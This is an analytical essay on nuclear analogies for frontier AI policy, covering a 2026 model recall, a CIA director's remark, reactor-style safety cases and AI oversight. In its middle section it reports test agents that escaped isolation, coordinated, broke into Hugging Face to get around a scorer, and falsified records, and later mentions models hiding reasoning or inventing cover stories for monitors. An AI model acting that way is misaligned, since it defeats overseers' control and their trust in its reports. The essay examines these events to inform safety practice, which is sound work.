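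Targeting foreign nationals is harder to defend. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the British officials who had helped test it could not. A rule based on nationality makes some sense against foreign companies that want to distil a model, though they could pay an American to open an account. But the apparent worry here was hackers, and the rule makes little sense against them.

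The recall also disrupted many users. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that their sales platforms and programming tools might be running the model even if they hadn't chosen it, because some software switches to the newest model automatically. It advised them to find every such connection and identify which staff were foreign nationals, in case access returned with conditions.

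By late June, American defenders at the National Security Agency (NSA) had also lost access to Mythos, according to reports that Slavo cites. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's chief had told him that Mythos 5 "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The New York Times reported that this account simplified a set of controlled tests in which the agency was using AI to identify flaws. The agency presumably wanted to continue the tests, since they were finding its weaknesses so quickly. The letter may not have been the only reason it lost access, because federal agencies were already under orders to phase out Anthropic's products.

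Insurance Journal reports that President Trump had recently told the national security agencies to use several AI suppliers and to seek assurances of uninterrupted access. After 12 June, every foreign company that relied on an American model had reason to want the same assurance. The most dependable way to get it is to run an open-weight model, which often means a Chinese one.

Whether foreign models made the recall pointless depends on which ability officials wanted to contain. If open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in June, as they did in Epoch AI's October estimate, no Chinese model available for download matched Mythos 5, and the United States had a lead to protect. But the recall was close to useless for containing the ability shown in the demonstration, because GPT-5.5 also had it and OpenAI, an American competitor, went on selling that model around the world.

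Nineteen days is about a tenth of a lead that size. That may be enough time to strengthen a model's safeguards against one jailbreak, but it is far too little to repair much of the world's software, judging by how few of the flaws Anthropic's AI found had fixes seven months after Project Glasswing began.

Anthropic warned that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry, because no company can prevent all such jailbreaks. A government could reasonably answer that more capable models should meet a stricter standard. By Anthropic's account, though, the letter contained no standard, so other developers could not tell what would trigger another recall. The recall was defensible as an emergency stop by officials who weren't sure what they were facing, but it would be a poor general rule.

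### Ratcliffe's sentence

Ratcliffe made his "digital nuclear weapons" remark on 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned. The CIA published the prepared text on 16 July. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) says that he and many of the president's national security and economic advisers had discussed the impact of frontier models, and that it would "not be misplaced" to refer to the models' capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

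Ratcliffe's prepared text contains no condition about misuse. The condition that Sputnik reported in Chinese is probably a mistranslation of "not misplaced". Ratcliffe departed slightly from the text when he spoke. AFP's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026) quotes him as saying "It would be...not misplaced". There is a small chance that the ellipsis replaces a relevant phrase, but AFP's version has no condition either. English headlines that didn't mention misuse were therefore probably right. The comparison was also broader than Sputnik made it seem, because Ratcliffe likened the abilities themselves to weapons, whoever had them.

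The remark changed in other ways as it spread. AFP's English headline keeps the comparison and drops only the word "digital". The Portuguese headline of AFP's *Chefe da CIA define modelos mais avançados de IA* (2026) has Ratcliffe describing the models as digital nuclear weapons rather than comparing them to such weapons. Sputnik's headline attributes the view to the White House, although Ratcliffe had mentioned only conversations with advisers. Insurance Journal joins the weapons phrase to another, about "rewriting the reality of conflict". Ratcliffe had used that phrase much earlier in the speech to describe AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together, with drones in Ukraine as his example.

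Slavo changed the meaning most. He refers in his headline to a CIA warning about "AI-Powered Nuclear Weapons", and writes in his first sentence that such weapons, which he calls digital, could increase rivalries between warring nations. Anyone who stopped before the second paragraph, where Ratcliffe's actual words appear, would imagine warheads controlled by AI.

OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly states that the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to the comparison. The controls came eighteen days before the speech. The database warns that its entries are not the OECD's official views, but somebody is likely to repeat the mistake because a government acting on a CIA director's warning makes a neat story.

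Ratcliffe named no model, gave no test result and did not mention the recall. The rest of the speech suggests he was thinking mainly of hacking. He warned that a country unable to protect its command-and-control systems might find its adversaries in charge. He also announced that he had raised the standing of the CIA's cyber intelligence centre, which he called a "sword", alongside a reorganised directorate for defence, which he called the "shield". Right after making the comparison, he promised to get his officers the best tools.

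Within three weeks, one part of the government kept the most advanced models from foreigners, while the head of another praised nearly 400 technology purchases in six months and wanted to move faster. These policies are compatible. Nuclear-armed states likewise try to keep improving their own weapons while preventing others from getting any. The comparison therefore fits American policy quite well, even though Ratcliffe offered no evidence that the models were as dangerous as it implies.

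### If a company owned the bomb

States also insist on owning nuclear weapons themselves. If frontier AI is like a nuclear weapon, a company seemingly should not control it, and people were making this argument months before the recall. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to ease its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its tools, according to Government Executive (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

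In March, Torenberg made the government's case with a story set in 1945, in which the bomb belongs to the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed maker of fast food and weapons. Truman wants to buy the two bombs it has in stock. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, replies that the board is not comfortable with using them on cities. He offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. McBombalds will keep its own arsenal, without the switch, and assures the president that its executives are trustworthy.

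The argument in the story has three premises:

1. Frontier AI is like a nuclear weapon, or soon will be.
2. An elected government, and no private company, should decide how to use a nuclear weapon.
3. A company that sets conditions on the government's use of its AI is making that decision.

If Torenberg's argument is right, Anthropic should have accepted the Pentagon's terms. He attributes the first premise to Amodei rather than arguing for it, and asks what follows if Amodei is right. The attribution is fair, given Amodei's remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, although that remark was about chips. Torenberg also grants that the American government will not always be the most responsible steward, but thinks anyone who objects must explain who else deserves the power.

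Siegler rejects the first premise because nuclear weapons exist only to destroy or deter, while even people who fear AI agree that it has good uses. He adds that anyone who takes the analogy seriously should want the government to take over AI development, which he says nobody serious proposes. That is an exaggeration, since Aschenbrenner had predicted such a takeover in 2024, but the Pentagon did not propose one. A government that discovered a company had its own atomic bombs would be unlikely to cancel its contract and let it keep them. Declaring a company a supply-chain risk is a way to deal with an unreliable vendor, which suggests that officials did not believe the first premise either.

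The third premise also has problems. Truman could not have bought an atomic bomb from anyone else, so a refusal by McBombalds would have left him without one. The Pentagon, however, signed a contract with OpenAI almost immediately. Siegler reports that OpenAI hurriedly amended the contract after a public backlash, and that Altman admitted the deal looked "sloppy". A supplier does not decide how the country fights by ruling out two uses when others are willing to sell. The premise would be much stronger if one company had a long lead over the rest.

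Anthropic stated its position most clearly in June, when it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic thereby accepts part of the second premise, because this process would give public officials a veto. Torenberg's argument also requires that the government be able to insist on uses the maker objects to. One can consistently believe that officials should be able to stop a company from releasing a model but not to compel it to help with surveillance.

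American nuclear law makes a similar distinction. Congress put all fissile material under government ownership in 1946, but it allowed companies to run reactors from 1954 and to own the fuel from 1964. Weapons have remained government property. Even someone who accepts the comparison therefore has to decide whether a given model is more like a bomb or a reactor, although the same model can be used both to find software exploits and to write sales reports.

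The only part of Torenberg's argument that holds up is his complaint that nobody elected Anthropic. The company's rules about surveillance and autonomous weapons may be good, but it can change them whenever it likes, and citizens who disagree cannot vote it out. The complaint applies equally to the rules of OpenAI, which got the contract. Torenberg's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, has a stake in the question because it has invested in OpenAI.

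### The president's sole authority

Gibbons shares this worry about concentrated power when she compares the head of an AI company to the US president, who can order a nuclear launch from anywhere on earth. An aide follows the president with a briefcase, the "football", and the president carries a card, the "biscuit", to prove his or her identity. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide.

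Gibbons acknowledges that a model release, unlike a missile launch, does its harm later and through other people. In June, the Commerce Department also overruled Amodei by letter in a single evening, whereas no official can lawfully veto a president's order to launch. Anthropic could switch off a model already in use around the world, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch. The comparison is closer for open weights, because neither the company nor the government can reverse a chief executive's decision to publish them.

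The president is also the only person who can order an American nuclear strike, whereas several companies can build frontier models, and the head of any of them can release one alone. A cautious chief executive therefore can't prevent a less cautious one from releasing a model. Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview did not stop OpenAI from selling GPT-5.5. Some members of Congress want to require a second signature for the first use of nuclear weapons. A similar requirement for model releases would restrain each company separately, but a rule for all of them would have to come from outside the companies.

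The case for a second signature is in one respect stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. The president's sole authority to launch them is usually defended on the grounds that a president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond. No company has to release a model that quickly. If a second opinion takes two weeks, the company loses some revenue, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that it can bear the loss.

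### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day Gibbons's article appeared, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. An executive order issued that day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*, so the accord is not specifically about AI that far exceeds humans. Its commitments are voluntary. In early December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

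Auditors would provide a second check on each company, which partly addresses the worry about sole authority, but they could not stop a release under a voluntary agreement. The accord also isn't the legal process that Anthropic asked for in June, because it doesn't specify when the government may recall a model, what evidence officials must show, or how a developer can appeal.

Nuclear powers have tried voluntary restraint as well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

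## The Hugging Face break-in and the nuclear power plant standard

A test ban restrains governments that intend to set off a bomb, but nobody intended an attack in the best-known AI accident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when hundreds of the AI agents in the test (models that work through long tasks on their own) escaped it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

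The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI intended to keep the tens of thousands of agents it launched apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One of the models in the test was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack began.

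Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The next day Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring program worked. Because of a fault in the test, many agents had impossible tasks. They had found another way to get the required answers, but expected the scorer to check their methods and disqualify them. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had not built. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

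The break-in did little damage compared with NotPetya, which cost $10 billion, and there were no reports of injuries. The lack of supervision was more worrying. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had not noticed its agents' dayslong hack.

OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot" too, and so did Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. The phrase doesn't suit an accident, since people fire warning shots on purpose and aim to miss. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Like other alarming claims about AI, the admission also served as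 advertising, but OpenAI then gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which a publicity stunt would not have required.

### From bombs to reactors

Comparisons with nuclear weapons explain very little about this incident. It happened because several ordinary faults coincided. The tasks were impossible, the agents were less isolated than OpenAI thought, and there was too little monitoring. No enemy was involved, and nobody stole or misused the model. Deterrence and export controls would not have prevented these faults.

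A power reactor is a better comparison. Its fuel is too weakly enriched to explode like an atomic bomb, but it keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and it melts if cooling fails. The main danger is therefore an accident, and the remedy is better engineering and more careful operation. The worst reactor accident in history, at Chernobyl in April 1986, also happened during a test. Operators had switched off several safety systems to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps.

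People had compared AI to nuclear reactors before. Altman suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). An opinion article in The Hill imagined companies racing to build fusion plants that work but that nobody can show are safe. A TIME essay, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, accused AI companies of invoking nuclear war while resisting "nuclear-level rigour" for the products they already sold. It argued that harms compound in engineering, so anyone who expects a dangerous system to be built on today's systems should regulate today's systems now. The July incident supports that argument because GPT-5.6 Sol was an ordinary commercial product.

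In October David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years, became a prominent advocate of the comparison. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI worked by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

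Robinson wanted AI companies to operate like airlines or nuclear plants, with redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

The headlines differed on what he was asking for. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) fits the passages that reporters quoted, which are about how companies work. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) describes a stronger demand, because a company can adopt a power plant's working habits by itself, but it takes a government to stop a company that doesn't.

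Reactors also fail periodically. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island accident, that some accidents are unavoidable in complicated systems whose parts quickly affect one another. Extra safety devices can make such systems more complicated. If he was right, the nuclear standard would make AI accidents rarer without eliminating them.

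### How reactor safety works

A typical reactor has several barriers between its radioactive material and the public. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and pipes hold the cooling water, and a thick concrete building surrounds them. Backup pumps and generators keep the water moving if the normal supply fails.

These layers need to fail independently. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 30 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses all power about once in 75,000 years. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both generators, the plant loses all power about once in 22,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted.

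Before starting a nuclear power plant, the operator has to argue that it is safe. In the United States, a licence application includes a safety analysis report, which shows how the plant would withstand accidents such as a broken cooling pipe. British engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case.

Someone outside the company then has to accept the argument. The NRC licenses American reactors, stations at least two inspectors at each site, and can shut a plant down. It also makes mistakes. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for several weeks because the owner didn't want to shut down early. When workers inspected the reactor, they found acid had eaten through its thick steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC kept the plant closed for two years.

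Davis-Besse also shows why incident reports matter. In September 1977 a valve there stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached them. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island. American plants must now notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and submit a detailed report on a significant event within 60 days. By comparison, California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents.

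The NRC set numerical goals in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent each to a neighbour's risk of dying suddenly in an accident of any kind and risk of dying of cancer. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the NRC also uses two simpler benchmarks. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. The NRC uses these numbers to guide its decisions, but they are not legal limits on individual plants. Across the roughly 95 American reactors, the core damage benchmark allows about one damaged core a century.

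Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American benchmark, even without counting several smaller accidents.

### What a safety case for a model would need

AI researchers have already borrowed the idea of a safety case. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues listed four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that more advanced AI advisers that have earned people's trust vouch for it.

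GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by the time Robinson's essay appeared, is a good test case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which Robinson helped to write. Without its safeguards, the model scored 100 percent on one test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a newer set of flaws, it scored 39 percent and also found two previously unknown flaws. Outside experts found that it could break into well-protected browsers.

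A safety case for releasing it would need at least the following:

1. A claim that evidence could refute. "Astra is safe" is too vague. A better claim would name a harm, the people with access, the tools the model can use and the highest acceptable chance of the harm in a year.

2. A list of ways the harm could happen. A criminal might get around the safeguards, an agent might exceed its instructions, or a thief might copy the weights.

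3. An argument for each item on the list. OpenAI could not argue that Astra is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, so it would have to rely on controls and on the model's own behaviour.

4. Evidence that the controls don't all fail together. Astra refuses to write demonstration exploits, and separate programs check its reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI would have to show that a trick that defeats the refusals doesn't also get past those programs.

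5. Conditions for withdrawing the model, and somebody outside the company with the power to reject the whole argument.

OpenAI does have some evidence about the model's behaviour. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives agents hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack targets that are off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none, a large improvement in the behaviour that caused trouble in July.

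On the other hand, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because the model has more control over what it writes and needs fewer written steps. OpenAI says Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require, but monitoring is one of the layers in the safety case, and it became less reliable as the model became more capable. If a plant's owner told the NRC that a new reactor behaved better but had instruments that were harder to read, the NRC would ask a lot of questions before letting it start.

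If OpenAI published the weights, most of this case would no longer apply, because it relies on controls that OpenAI would lose. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that even versions modified by other people were safe, which is feasible only if the model is too weak to do serious harm.

### Why nobody can give a failure rate

A reactor engineer would next ask how often all this fails, and no AI developer can give a reliable answer. Even if a model makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 20,000 agents running, that would mean up to 60 failures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

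Even 30,000 attempts would help only if the test resembled real use. A pump that starts in every monthly test will probably start in an emergency, but Robinson pointed out that AI models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently outside them, according to Japan Today. Attackers cause a similar problem because they keep looking for new tricks after the developer has tested the old ones.

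The July agents were also far from independent. They pooled what they learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent's discovery could therefore change the behaviour of hundreds, much as one tsunami disabled the generators at Fukushima. Reactor instruments can fail, but unlike a reactor, the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

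Reactor engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining failure rates for valves, pumps and generators, drawn from decades of records. An AI model may be out of date within months, and nobody knows how well its record predicts its successor's behavior.

It isn't clear which AI events to count. Core damage is a useful measure because it has a definition and usually happens before anyone outside the plant gets hurt. An AI equivalent might be an agent entering a computer system without permission and going unnoticed for an hour. If this happened once in a year across five companies running frontier agents, the rate would be 0.2 per company-year, 2,000 times the benchmark for core damage. The target needn't be as strict, because most such events would be much less serious than core damage. A regulator could at least see whether the rate was rising.

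Nuclear engineers also lacked good risk estimates for a long time. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, 29 years before the NRC adopted its goals. The first big attempt to calculate the risk of a meltdown came out in 1975. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, after reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. By then, American plants had containment buildings, backup systems, licences and inspectors. AI companies could likewise adopt layers of defence, incident reports and outside inspection before anyone can calculate a failure rate.

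Inspection may be the most urgent of these. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days, at OpenAI's invitation. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important that the report doesn't mention. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the draft. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have that worry, because they would not need an invitation.

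METR has since said that investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reports. An agency like the NRC could demand all of this.

### Whether strict rules stalled nuclear power

Nuclear power is an awkward example for people who want AI's benefits soon. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Georgia's two new reactors, finished in 2023 and 2024, were seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Critics of the NRC blame rules that kept changing during construction. The country burned more coal instead. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the critics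 are right, safety rules led to many deaths by increasing the use of coal.

The same could happen with AI. Strict rules might delay medical research or software repairs, and users might switch to developers in countries with weaker rules. The loss would be easy to overlook because nobody could identify the patients a delayed model would have helped.

One reply is that regulation was only part of the problem. Reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. South Korea also regulated its reactors, yet its construction costs fell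 for decades.

Accidents also harm the industry itself. After Fukushima, Japan switched off all its reactors and Germany decided to close its reactors permanently, although nothing had gone wrong at them. An AI company that opposes strict rules has to consider what governments would do after a disaster at a competitor.

Robinson's other example, aviation, may be the best reply. Regulators certify every type of airliner and investigate every serious crash, and flying has become far safer and far more common, so strict safety rules can coexist with rapid growth. Airliners have an advantage over American reactors because manufacturers build hundreds of nearly identical ones and can spread the cost of approval over all of them. A hosted AI model would have a similar advantage, because one approval would cover millions of users.

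Speed is a bigger difficulty. The NRC took about three and a half years to review NuScale's small reactor design. A review that slow would amount to a ban on new models, since a frontier model can lose its lead within months. A workable scheme would probably license a developer's general methods once, as governments do with airlines, and then check each model within weeks. Reviewers would also have to check for the right thing. OpenAI could tolerate the thirteen-day delay of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the delay did not prevent the July test, which included that model and began before the delay ended.

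Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending more on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Similarly, a power plant's safety layers are valuable only if the operator doesn't respond to each new one by running the reactor harder.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did instead

OpenAI's own policy contains some of the nuclear approach. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra after the model crossed that threshold, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI then released the model to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to all paying ChatGPT users. The pause counts in OpenAI's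 favour, but the company set the threshold, measured the model, chose the safeguards and judged them adequate itself. A reactor operator may do only some of that alone.

In late September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic had held back GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with them, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its own behaviour. Its case is much closer to a reactor failing an inspection. The decision delayed OpenAI's next launch only until November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

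That month, many employees at both companies no longer believed that the most advanced internal models could be released safely, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. Researchers said that some models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Employees of several companies thought that their executives had lost touch with the risks. These accounts are anonymous and include no test results, so they are weaker evidence than METR's transcripts, but they fit OpenAI's published finding that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

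One option under discussion was to stop releasing frontier models and sell narrower products based on them. This would reduce misuse by outsiders, but the companies would still run the models internally. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The reactor comparison is helpful here because a nuclear plant needs its licence before it loads fuel, whether or not it ever sells electricity. The closest AI equivalent to loading fuel is when a company first runs a model as an agent on networked computers, which may be months before release. The July test included a model that OpenAI had not released, and the agents reached Hugging Face from inside the company. A licence required only for releases would not have applied to that model.

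## What the nuclear comparison achieves

Robinson's appeal to nuclear plants is the last of seven cases. In order of date, they are:

| Speaker | Words used | Thing compared | Evidence at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI that improves itself is like Fermi's pile | How suddenly growth can start | Fermi's calculation, with no equivalent for AI | Researchers tried to estimate r |
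| Center for AI Safety and signatories, May 2023 | "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | Priority for governments | The signatories' judgement | Bletchley summit, safety institutes |
| Wright, February 2025 | "Manhattan Project 2" | A national effort | DeepSeek-R1 had just matched OpenAI's o1 | Genesis Mission, with no new money in the order |
| Altman, July 2025 | Scientists at Trinity asking what they had done | Builders' feelings | One email that GPT-5 answered well | OpenAI released GPT-5 to everyone |
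| Krishnan, April 2026 | "Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb" | Power to coerce | Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview | OpenAI sold a similar model within weeks |
| Ratcliffe, June 2026 | "akin to digital nuclear weapons" | Abilities of frontier models | None in the speech | Fable 5 returned to the public the next day |
| Robinson, October 2026 | AI companies should work like nuclear plants | Safety practice | The July break-in and his years at OpenAI | Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors |

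The strongest comparisons were not backed by the strongest evidence. Krishnan had the most test results and disclaimed any equivalence in destructive power, while Ratcliffe directly likened models to weapons and cited no results. Release policy did not match the language either, as powerful models became more widely available soon after Altman, Krishnan and Ratcliffe each made their remarks.

### Lessons from 43 works

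Scholars have used the comparison at greater length and with more care. For her review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work on AI that also used terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "atoms for peace". To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that recommended nothing. After adding some from other works' reference lists, she had 43, which she sorted by the problem they address:

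- Early development: the years when physicists knew a bomb was possible but had not built one, and the first attempts to control it.
- International security: deterrence, technology races, and limits on supplies such as chips.
- International institutions and agreements: above all the IAEA, and how inspectors could verify a treaty.
- Domestic safety rules: the newest group, which borrows from nuclear power. One work looks at liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, up to a limit, and requires insurance.

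Hatz's main finding is that much of the work comparing AI to nuclear weapons doesn't need the two technologies to be closely alike, because it uses nuclear history for purposes other than copying a policy. This bears on the critics' usual objection, which is that the technologies are too different.

One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into MAIM, and their critics could then state exactly where the two differ. The comparison also provides warnings. In one of the works Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American version of the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in the leader's advantage. Differences between AI and nuclear weapons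 can also produce warnings, such as the objections to an IAEA for software.

The third purpose is to make bolder policies respectable. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt to argue for international control. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite that history when they propose comparable powers over AI.

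Hatz makes a good case for the concepts and warnings, because readers can check each one against the facts of AI. The precedent for bold policies is weaker, because governments seriously discussed international control but failed to agree on it. Her selection rules also favour her conclusion. A scholar who thought there was nothing to learn from nuclear history would probably not have written one of these works, and her rules excluded critics who said so without a detailed nuclear case.

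Her finding doesn't extend to speeches or headlines, which she did not study. An author with thirty pages can explain exactly where chips resemble uranium and where they don't, but Ratcliffe made his comparison in one sentence. Scholars can reason well with an analogy, but this is no evidence that ministers or newspaper readers do.

### How a metaphor can steer policy

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including brains, aliens, slaves, electricity and pollutants, and notes what each brings to policymakers' attention. Maas uses nuclear weapons as his example of a "critical strategic asset", a frame that emphasises geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. He lists weapons of mass destruction separately and links them to worries about terrorism and about tracing an attack to its source. Existential risk is another entry,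 which raises the question of whether to pause AI development.

Someone who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons could adopt any of these three agendas. Robinson's reactors belong to another entry, complex systems prone to "normal accidents".

Maas argues that metaphors can affect what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems get on the agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts treat the technology. For more than a decade, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. According to Maas, this enlarged the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In court, people suing the makers of image generators have called the generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Defenders instead compare training to an inspector measuring every picture,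 which would make it harder to call training a breach of copyright.

These examples make the influence plausible but don't show how large it was. The United States would probably have wanted a cyber command however it described the internet, because foreign governments were already breaking into its networks.

### Five effects

The comparison's clearest achievement has been to attract attention. The president of the European Commission quoted the extinction statement within four months, and Krishnan's title must have drawn readers whom a title about exploit development would not. Vividness has limits, though. LawAI cites an argument that campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines benefited from focusing on the injuries, but that this approach worked less well against "killer robots". Landmines had already maimed thousands of people when the campaigns made their case. No AI model has caused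 harm on the scale of Hiroshima, so people who liken AI to the bomb have to point to the bomb's victims instead. The attention doesn't seem to distract people much from present harms, since extinction headlines barely reduced concern about them in experiments.

Treating a technology as a weapon makes secrecy and state control seem sensible. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Aschenbrenner's secure site and Torenberg's story about McBombalds both apply similar reasoning to AI. But the history is less encouraging than this reasoning requires. Grace's study of Szilard's efforts found at best limited or ambiguous success, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation requires. A government that classified AI research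 would also hide it from outsiders like METR, which found problems that OpenAI had missed.

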